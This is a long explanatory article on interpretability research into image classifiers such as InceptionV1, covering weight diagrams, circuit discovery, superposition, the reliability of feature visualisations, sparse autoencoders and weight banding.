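ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

In y, the linear parts, (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, cancel. The even parts are both |a − b|/2 and add up to the whole output. Expanded weights keep only the linear parts, so they discard this unit's entire output. The hand-made edge filter and its mirror image cancelled in the same way when the ReLU was left out.

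InceptionV1 contains real neurons of this kind. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and a smooth area on the other, as often happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that the group had not expected to find them. These neurons feed boundary detectors such as mixed3b:345, which responds to the transition in either direction. If a is the amount of fine detail on the left and b the amount on the right, the boundary detector resembles y. Two layers before the boundary detector, conv2d2:89 strongly influences several of the high-low frequency detectors. Yet its expanded weights to mixed3b:345 are almost blank, because fine detail on a given side excites the boundary detector in one context and inhibits it in the other.

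Looking at each layer separately avoids the problem but requires more diagrams. Another option is to compute the ordinary derivative for individual images. In the toy example, the derivative of y with respect to a is 1 when a is larger than b and −1 when it is smaller, so individual derivatives can reveal both cases. Averaging them over many images would make them cancel again, so they have to stay separate or be sorted into groups. *Visualizing Weights* also suggests finding the largest derivative that any input can produce, which would be 1 here.

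The curve diagrams also leave out a ReLU, so they carry a milder form of the same risk. A grid between two neurons may be blank because opposite effects through different bottleneck channels cancel out, or vivid because of a bottleneck channel that is usually at zero, in which case the connection seldom matters. Neither error would easily produce a neat set of rotated curves, so the main finding seems sound, but the exact strengths in the grids are less reliable than their shapes.

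### When a large weight is not an important one

Drawing a weight diagram starts with the largest weights, but in a ReLU network the size of a weight is partly arbitrary.

Take a hidden unit h = ReLU(w · x + b) that feeds a later unit through a weight v, so that it contributes v·h. Multiply w and b by some number c greater than 0, and divide v by c. Because c is positive, it passes straight through the ReLU:

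ReLU(c·w · x + c·b) = c · ReLU(w · x + b) = c·h

The contribution to the later unit is now (v/c) · (c·h) = v·h, as before. If a unit has several outgoing weights, dividing them all by c keeps every contribution the same. The network's output is the same for every input, so even a method like Rolnick and Körding's can recover such weights only up to a choice of c.

With c = 10, the hand-made edge filter's weights change from −1 and 1 to −10 and 10. The activation for the dark-to-bright patch rises from 18 to 180, and the outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.1, so the second-layer unit still receives 18. But someone who ranks that unit's inputs by weight may now leave this channel out of the diagram because its weight is smaller.

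Rescaling by c does not change the signs or shape of the pattern in a kernel slice, because it multiplies the whole slice by the same positive number. A slice that traces an arch will still trace it. Rescaling the bottleneck channels also leaves expanded weights across the bottleneck unchanged, because c and 1/c cancel in the product. However, c can distort the comparison between slices from different input channels, which the researcher uses to decide what to draw. Ranking by the weight multiplied by the activation would be safer, because that product stays the same, but the ranking would then depend on which images the researcher uses.

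Even with sensible units, a diagram leaves out most connections. The layer mixed3a has 256 channels, so a curve detector with a 5×5 window has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights. A typical figure shows a few slices, and a diagram of the largest weights can't show whether the small contributions add up or mostly cancel. Suppose that on some image ten inputs contribute 1 each, and the other 246 make contributions of size 0.05. The small contributions add up to 12.3 if they are all positive, which is more than the ten large ones together, but typically to less than 1 if their signs are random.

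*Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights and says that nobody knows how much they contribute to the network's behaviour. The tail is harder to dismiss for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, because a minor input may matter a great deal for one of them. The article mentions some hope that networks with few non-zero weights would solve the problem, but calls it speculative whether the lessons would carry over to ordinary networks. Later evidence is not encouraging, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing individual weights from a trained vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, made its weights more modular but not its computation.

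### Finding circuits automatically

Researchers can also test whether a particular neuron's small weights matter by deleting them and observing the effect. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) automated this in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They chose a target channel, scored every kernel slice leading to it, deleted the lowest-scoring slices, and compared the channel's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs. They did not retrain the network, so the circuit that remained was already part of the original network.

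Hamblin and colleagues' preferred score multiplies each value that a slice produces by the derivative of the target with respect to that value, then averages the absolute results. Rescaling a hidden unit by c has opposite effects on these two factors, so the score stays the same, but the size of the weights changes. In AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other networks, scores that used derivatives preserved the target better than weight size did. They explain that a slice may have large weights and still matter little to the channel under study.

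The number of slices a channel needed varied greatly. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparser weights, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original activations after losing half their slices. Some still did after losing 99.9%, while others degraded quickly. So only some neurons need the long tail, and nobody can tell which from the weights alone.

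Hamblin and colleagues reduced one of the simpler channels, in AlexNet's third layer, from 12,864 slices to 13. That was few enough to draw the entire circuit back to the pixels, and it seemed mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre. The feature visualisation of the original channel had suggested something much more complicated.

A channel in the fourth layer appeared to detect concentric circles, and its results resemble those for the curve detectors. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs at many sizes and orientations, then extracted a circuit for each of two arcs with different orientations. Each circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes but no longer responded to other orientations. Fewer than a tenth of the slices in the two circuits combined belonged to both. The channel also responded negatively to right-angled corners, apparently through separate circuits,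 which would help it tell circles from squares.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues tested automatic methods against a known circuit. Olah and colleagues had traced a car neuron in InceptionV1 to three neurons in the previous layer that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. Rajaram and colleagues gave their program 100 photographs of cars. It scored pairs of neurons in successive layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the later one, and kept five neurons per layer. These included all four neurons in Olah's circuit, along with several others that responded to cars.

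They then trained InceptionV1 on composite images, each of which combined two familiar things, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. Blocking the neurons that the program had chosen for one of these things sharply reduced accuracy on the classes that contained it. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the network responded to images of a sports car with a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. Blocking neurons chosen for their large weights had a negligible effect, as did blocking random ones. This comparison supports the suspicion that weight size alone is a poor guide, but it does not refute the original diagrams, because they also relied on human labelling.

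Since 2025, much of this work has moved to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, exchange information between the patches through attention, and add each component's output to a running total called the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes circuits made of patterns that sparse autoencoders find in this stream. One closely resembles the InceptionV1 curve circuit. Colour-contrast detectors feed a line detector, the line detector feeds a curve detector, and both feed a detector for the upper half of a curve. Finding the same sequence in such a different network makes it less likely that the original researchers imagined it.

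The paper measures how much of the score for the correct label a circuit retains, from 0% for an empty circuit to 100% for the full model, averaged over circuit sizes. On a standard vision transformer, the circuits retained 94%, compared with 61% for circuits made of single neurons. The researchers also used a circuit to discover that the network's "freight car" label depended partly on graffiti. Deleting one such misleading pattern for each of seven classes made the network better at distinguishing each object from the things that usually appear with it, with almost no loss of accuracy. The circuits skip over attention, so they do not explain how information moves between patches.

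Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for the connections between a transformer's components rather than the components. They pair each image with a copy in which another program has painted over the object. They then apply activation patching to one connection at a time, replacing its value with the one from the painted-over copy. If the score for the correct label barely drops, they leave the connection out of the circuit. The resulting circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. The researchers also used circuits to defend a network against misleading text in images, by suppressing the activity that the text produced along the relevant connections.

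An awkward fact about all such programs is that the circuit depends on the example images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, note that swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for equally good ones can change the "crocodile" circuit unpredictably. Their remedy is to run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the images, each of which omits any given image with probability 0.6, and to keep only the components that appear in more than 95% of the runs. They prove that the decision to include or exclude a component then stays the same for up to r changes to the set of images, where

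r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, rounded down to 1

With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing one photograph cannot alter those decisions. This guarantee is modest, but larger image sets allow stronger ones.

On ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, the stable circuits were also smaller and scored higher than circuits from the ordinary search. They used 34% of the channels, compared with 70%, and recognised 95% of ImageNet test images of their own class, compared with 83%. The complete network recognised 78%.

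The scoring probably explains why the circuits outperform the full network. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Removing the channels that support other labels pushes a circuit in that direction. The conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* similarly proposes that a full network needs inhibition to settle the competition between interfering pathways. The gap is widest on ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, where the stable circuits recognise 94% and the complete network 7%. A circuit that succeeds on images where the network fails may detect crocodiles well, but it cannot accurately explain how the network classified those images.

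## Whether the picture attached to a neuron can be trusted

Weight diagrams of InceptionV1 depend on their labels, most of which are feature visualisations. Some of these pictures are hard to turn into a label. Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues rule out the idea that it detects a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its feature visualisation contains a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

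Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), *Feature Visualization* helped popularise the idea. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth, which may be one reason the group at OpenAI understood the early layers best.

### Twenty-five connections behind one weight

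Suppose 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, feeds a later neuron through a weight of 2. When 4e:55 has an activation of 3, it adds 6 to the later neuron's sum, whether the image shows a cat or a car. If the later neuron detects cats, the weight helps when the image shows a cat and interferes when it shows a car, but a diagram would show only the weight of 2.

The layout of the kernel slice is no easier to interpret. In a detector for whole cats, we would expect the weights from a face detector to be positive in the upper part of the grid, and those from a leg detector to be positive in the lower part. Since 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and cars, the same grid has to work for all three.

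If the later neuron is also polysemantic, the possible meanings of the connection multiply. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually. Ablation doesn't separate them either, because setting the weight to zero removes all 25 at once.

### Why a network might mix cats with cars

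Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation after following a car detector through InceptionV1. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars, but the next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain the mixture.

They call this superposition, and they suspect that it saves neurons. A small invented example shows how it could work. Four neurons, n₁ to n₄, each detect one breed of dog, with an activation of 1 when that breed is present. A car gives all four an activation of 0.5. Two units in the next layer recover the original information:

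car = ReLU(0.5 · (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) − 0.5)

breed 1 = ReLU(n₁ − (n₂ + n₃ + n₄)/3)

| In the photograph | n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄ | Car unit | Breed 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Breeds 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Four neurons now hold five features, and the next layer can read them correctly as long as they appear one at a time. When two breeds appear together, it detects a car that isn't there. If such photographs are rare, the occasional mistake may be worth accepting for an extra feature. Larger layers have more room for extra features, because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The closer two directions are to a right angle, the less one feature interferes with reading the other.

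Anyone looking at n₁ alone would find that it responds to a dog breed and, more weakly, to cars, and would call it polysemantic. No single neuron would correspond to the car feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning form in one of its small artificial networks. It says that superposition probably occurs in real networks too, but that its findings about geometry and learning are much less certain to carry over. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* says that superposition may explain only some polysemantic neurons.

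### What people can predict from the pictures

Even when a neuron has a single meaning, people can draw the wrong conclusion from its picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiments on how well people predict activations in a network's intermediate layers. They showed participants two photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked which was the strong one. Participants who guessed would be right 50% of the time. To help them, they were given reference images for the channel, either feature visualisations or the ImageNet photographs with the most extreme activations.

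| Reference images | Photographs | Feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 10 participants | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 23 participants | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, 23 participants | 73% | 65% |

Feature visualisations clearly helped, since participants without any reference images did little better than chance. But photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

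Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage, because the two images in the question were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how a network handles natural images, which is hard to dispute. A more serious limitation is that they chose the most extreme photographs available, so their scores are close to the best anyone could expect.

Defenders of feature visualisation could still argue that it separates features that photographs show together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a channel detects, but a synthetic picture should contain only what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1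 channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more strongly.

The experiment involved 323 online workers and two of the researchers. The online workers were right about 67% of the time with feature visualisations, 60% with no reference images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and feature visualisations. The differences between the kinds of reference image were not significant. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%.

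The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so misunderstanding or carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. However, a fixed square is crude, because it may cover only half of the important part, or cover that part and much else. Scores also varied widely between channels. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to chance on many others.

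### Newer and larger networks

A larger network than InceptionV1 might have less need for superposition, because it has more neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with a version of the two-photograph task, and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

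None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newest architectures than on the oldest. Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for every network.

Those scores of 80% come from the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. This is still a very strong response, but accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. A label based on the strongest responses may therefore be a poor guide to a unit's ordinary behaviour. The curve detectors' many weak activations raised a similar concern.

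Participants can score above chance on the two-photograph task without being shown what strongly activates the unit, a flaw discovered only recently. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references and rule out whichever photograph resembled them.

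In the original comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 or 27 points above its own, so their order reverses. Small differences between networks in the 2023 results are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over feature visualisations is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed no weakly activating references.

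### Whether a network processes the picture as it would a photograph

Human studies can't show whether people are misreading a faithful picture or the picture misrepresents the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for a test that doesn't involve people. They reasoned that if a feature visualisation explains how InceptionV1 recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat does as it passes through the network.

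They used feature visualisations of the last layer, where each unit stands for a known label. For every layer they calculated the rank correlation r between the activations from two images, which is high if both images activate the same units most strongly. They then put the result on a scale:

similarity = (r for picture and photograph of the same class − r for photographs of different classes) / (r for photographs of the same class − r for photographs of different classes)

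For example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3, and a cat photograph and the "cat" visualisation have a correlation of 0.32. The similarity is then (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A similarity of 1 would mean that the visualisation resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 would mean that it resembles a cat photograph no more closely than an aeroplane photograph does.

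The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a feature visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low values extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

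That conclusion is fair for pictures of whole classes, which have to pass through every layer. It less clearly applies to the curve detectors, which have only a few layers beneath them. The test also compares all the units in a layer at once. A picture could activate the few units that matter for cats and still get a low score, because photographs of cats also contain sofas and grass, which activate other units.

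Anyone who controls a network can alter it so that the pictures attached to its neurons misrepresent how it processes photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on those pictures.

### How little a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what any picture of this kind can guarantee, even if better software could improve it. They imagine an ideal method that finds exactly which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. They then ask how well someone with this information can predict the activation for another image.

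A trivial way to predict a unit's activation on a new image is to guess halfway between its lowest and highest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit there is another with the same two pictures and the same two values, and any prediction rule must do badly on at least one of them. No method can even guarantee to tell from the pictures whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

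A unit that sees only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is enough to show the problem.

| Patch (left pixel, right pixel) | Unit A: 0.9 · left + 0.1 · right | Unit B: 0.1 · left + 0.9 · right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units are most active on a white patch and least active on a black one, so their ideal feature visualisations are identical, even though A almost ignores the right pixel and B almost ignores the left.

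The earlier result that an AlexNet first-layer filter looks like its own best patch holds when the total contrast of the patch is fixed. The best patch then divides that contrast between the pixels in proportion to their weights, so the weights are visible in the picture. If each pixel has its own limit instead, every pixel with a positive weight goes to full brightness, however small the weight.

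Geirhos and colleagues found that, among the classes of function they examined, the pictures were fully reliable only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. Someone who also knows that the activation can change only slowly from one image to the next can at least use the pictures to tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

These worst-case results show that a feature visualisation is not guaranteed to be reliable. Visualisations of real units may be much more reliable than the worst case, and participants in Borowski's experiments did predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using the pictures to form hypotheses about a unit, then confirming those hypotheses by other means.

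### Checking a picture against photographs and drawings

Supporters of feature visualisation had recommended much the same thing. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" of a network. Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisations and photographs make up for each other's weaknesses. Everything in a feature visualisation is there because it raised the unit's activation, so it is evidence of what causes the unit to activate. Photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and may reveal a second kind of thing that activates it.

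The group also tested the curve detectors with drawn curves and the other methods described earlier, and the results supported the label fairly well. The same approach works for more complicated neurons but takes more effort. For instance, to test a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads from any direction, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles.

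The occlusion experiment partly tests the simplest way of combining photographs with feature visualisations. Participants who saw five photographs and four feature visualisations did no better than those who saw only one kind of image. But they spent a few seconds on each question, whereas the group at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying neurons, so the result is better evidence about a quick look at a pair of pictures than about a long investigation.

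Looking only at the photographs that a unit responds to most strongly can lead to the mistake that the harder version of the two-photograph task exposed. Gorton avoids this by dividing the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampling photographs from each.

Feature visualisations have improved since 2017, but these checks are still needed. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method whose pictures of whole classes look cleaner and less repetitive than earlier ones, including on vision transformers. It also reports that every method it compared, including its own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

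### Directions in place of neurons

None of these checks makes 4e:55 any less polysemantic. If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to look for combinations that each have one meaning, instead of labelling single neurons. Such a combination is called a direction because it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton applied to InceptionV1's early layers. It approximates the list of activations x at one position in the image as

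x ≈ b + f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + …

where b is a constant list, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern, which is never negative. There are usually more patterns than neurons. Training adjusts the patterns to make the approximation accurate, but adds a penalty in proportion to the total of the strengths, so that only a few patterns are active at once.

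The invented dog neurons show why the penalty helps. A car gives the activations 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The autoencoder could represent them as half of each breed, with a total strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2, or as a separate car pattern, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a strength of 1. Both representations are exact, but the car pattern has half the penalty, so training favours it.

Gorton's autoencoders filled the gaps among the curve detectors and also helped explain some neurons that Olah and colleagues had struggled with. Olah's group could not categorise conv2d1:44, a neuron in the second layer, which turned out to help detect brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex stripes. Another neuron, mixed3b:376, responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to separate it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

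Weight diagrams can use directions as well. If d is a pattern in one layer and e a pattern in the next, the weight between them at window position (u, v) is

W(u, v) = Σ d(i) · W(u, v, i, j) · e(j), summed over i and j

This gives a separate grid for each pair of meanings, which the 25 connections lacked. The formula leaves out the ReLU after the second layer's weighted sum, so it carries the same risk as expanded weights.

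Finding every direction in InceptionV1 has been harder than Gorton first assumed. The network splits most of its layers into branches with different window sizes, and Gorton initially trained autoencoders on single branches of mixed3a and mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. A later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so the results about them still hold, but the single-branch autoencoders must have missed other features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of superposition across layers, which would be even harder to separate one layer at a time. It describes an overall understanding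 of the network as future work.

Other methods can also find directions, and some may work better than a sparse autoencoder. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared directions using an automatic measure of interpretability. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single neurons, but those from K-means, a standard method that sorts data into clusters, scored higher still.

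### Whether the new labels are any better

A direction still needs a label, and researchers usually get one by looking at the photographs that activate it most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead proposes intervening on a vision network connected to a language model that describes images. The method gives the vision network a blank white image, artificially activates one direction, and has the language model describe the result. Since the image is empty, the description can't come from things that merely tend to appear alongside the feature. But strongly activating one direction on a white image may put the network in a state that photographs never produce. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same worry about feature visualisations.

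Colin and colleagues tested how well people could interpret directions, using tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each direction, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs, and heatmaps of where in those photographs the direction was active. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

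| Network | Trained on | Pointing score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 3.68 |

People could therefore often tell where a direction would be active. The four general-purpose networks all scored below ViT-B, the classifier of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2, but it had the lowest pointing score and their descriptions of its directions agreed least, so confidence in having understood a feature is evidently a poor sign of having understood it.

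Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict how interpretable a network was, although the study covered only six networks and could have missed a moderate relationship. The best predictor was whether directions were active in small, well-defined areas of the image. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar relationship among single units and found none. The two results may be compatible, since one study compares whole networks and the other compares units, but neither is conclusive.

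Because such experiments are expensive, most researchers judge autoencoders for vision networks by automatic measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct the activations or how few patterns they use at once. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several of these measures with a test that comes closer to human judgement:

1. A program divides photographs into patches and writes a caption for each.
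2. A language model reads the captions from five photographs that strongly activate a direction, together with the activation for each patch, and proposes what the direction detects.
3. A language model uses that proposal to predict the activations for ten more photographs, five that strongly activate the direction and five random ones.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

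Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method in a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with this score or with one another. So an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer accurately from a few patterns even when those patterns mean nothing to a person.

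## Horizontal bands in the last layer of image classifiers

*Visualizing Weights* recommends a quick way to visualise weights without labelling the input channels, by condensing all of a filter's kernel slices into one colour image. In several well-known image classifiers, these images showed that the filters in the last convolutional layer consist of horizontal stripes.

### Squeezing hundreds of channels into three colours

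The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). At each position in its window, a filter in a deep layer has one weight for each of several hundred input channels. NMF looks for a few fixed mixtures of channels, called factors, and approximates the weights at every position by adding these factors in varying amounts:

W(u, v, i) ≈ s₁(u, v) · c₁(i) + s₂(u, v) · c₂(i) + s₃(u, v) · c₃(i)

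Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the factors, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the amounts of each at position (u, v). The amounts are never negative, so a program can display them as the brightness of red, green and blue. Standard NMF doesn't allow negative numbers in the factors either, but many weights are negative, so *Visualizing Weights* uses a "one-sided" version that allows them in the factors.

For example, a hypothetical filter has a 3 × 3 window and four input channels, and the three positions in each row have the same weights. Its first factor is (2, 1, 0, 0) and its second is (0, 0, 1, 1).

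| Row of the window | Weights for channels 1 to 4 | Factor 1 (red) | Factor 2 (green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Centre | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The image has a red stripe at the top, a green one in the middle and a dim yellow one at the bottom, where red and green light combine. Two factors reproduce all 36 weights exactly. With hundreds of channels and only three factors, the match is approximate, although *Visualizing Weights* reports that a few factors often account for much of the variation.

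The red stripe does not show that channel 1 has twice the weight of channel 2, or what either channel responds to. When a program factorises each neuron separately, red may stand for a different mixture of channels in each picture. A factor may also combine detectors for opposite patterns. For example, a boundary detector responds to a change from fine detail to smoothness in either direction, and the basic method puts the input detectors for both directions into one factor. The ReLU clips each channel separately, so a factor does not correspond to any single value that the network computes.

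Factors are easier to interpret when related neurons share them. *Visualizing Weights* factorised the weights from the layer conv2d2 to six high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and found that two factors accounted for much of these weights. One factor represented fine detail and the other smooth areas, and the six detectors combined them in different arrangements. The researchers could then identify the neurons that contributed most to each factor and label them with feature visualisations.

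### A pattern that looked like a bug

Ludwig Schubert, a member of the group that studied InceptionV1, came across the horizontal bands by accident and thought they were a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues then investigated, and in *Weight Banding* (2021) they report finding the bands in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. No individual weight was unusual, but the filters in these layers were so uniform that they looked quite different from filters elsewhere in the network. Some filters had slightly more weight in the centre of the middle band.

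In a perfectly banded filter, each weight depends on the input channel and the vertical position in the window, but not on the horizontal position. Moving a feature horizontally within the window therefore does not change the filter's output, but moving it vertically can.

Most work on circuits concerned a few neurons at a time, whereas bands extend across a whole layer. *Branch Specialization* lists weight banding as one of three such "structural phenomena". Another is equivariance, in which a network contains transformed copies of a detector, such as rotated curve detectors.

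### What averaging throws away

Petrov and colleagues suspected that the bands were related to global average pooling, a step near the end of many classifiers that reduces each channel to the average of its activations. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a replacement for fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every activation. Global average pooling has no weights to train, and the averages change little when an object moves within the photograph.

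The drawback is that the average doesn't record where the activations were. Suppose that one channel responds to sky and another to grass, and consider a single column of four positions. Turning the photograph upside down leaves both averages unchanged. Now add a unit that computes

ReLU(sky one row above + grass one row below − 1)

with values outside the column counted as 0.

| Row | Upright: sky, grass | Upright: new unit | Upside down: sky, grass | Upside down: new unit |
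|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The new unit's average distinguishes the two photographs. If its weights were the same across a wider window, its filter would have a band for sky above a band for grass. The ReLU is essential here too, because without it the unit's average would depend only on the average amounts of sky and grass, apart from effects at the edges of the image.

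Petrov and colleagues hypothesise that real bands work similarly, as a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise discard. They point out that the weights of AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which can treat each position differently, vary strongly with vertical position. So at least one network without bands also uses the vertical layout of photographs.

### Changing one thing at a time

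To find out what causes the bands, Petrov and colleagues built a simplified classifier and trained it on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The network had six groups of convolutions separated by pooling, followed by global average pooling over a 7 × 7 grid and a fully connected layer with 1,001 outputs. Clear bands appeared reliably in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

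They then retrained the network with various changes.

| Change | Bands in layer 5b |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| All photographs rotated by 90° | Vertical |
| Global average pooling removed | None |
| Averaging along each row only | None, but clear bands in the preceding layer, 5a |

Several other changes to the network left the bands in place.

Rotating the photographs was a check for bugs. A fault in the training software that always favoured rows over columns would have produced horizontal bands again, but the bands turned with the photographs, so their direction must come from the data. This is probably because photographs have a consistent up and down, with sky usually above ground, while most scenes look just as natural when mirrored.

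Mirroring probably doesn't fully explain the bands. Left-right symmetry would explain why the two sides of a filter match, but not why the middle matches them. For example, a row of weights such as 2, 0, 2 is symmetrical but doesn't form an even band.

Removing global average pooling let the fully connected layer receive all 49 grid positions separately, which eliminated the bands. It also increased the layer's weights 49-fold, from about half a million to about 25 million with 512 channels, and the network overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training photographs that don't carry over to new ones. Petrov and colleagues call the result "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling causes the bands. But the change affected both the information reaching the last layer and the number of weights available to memorise photographs, so overfitting may have contributed to the bands' disappearance.

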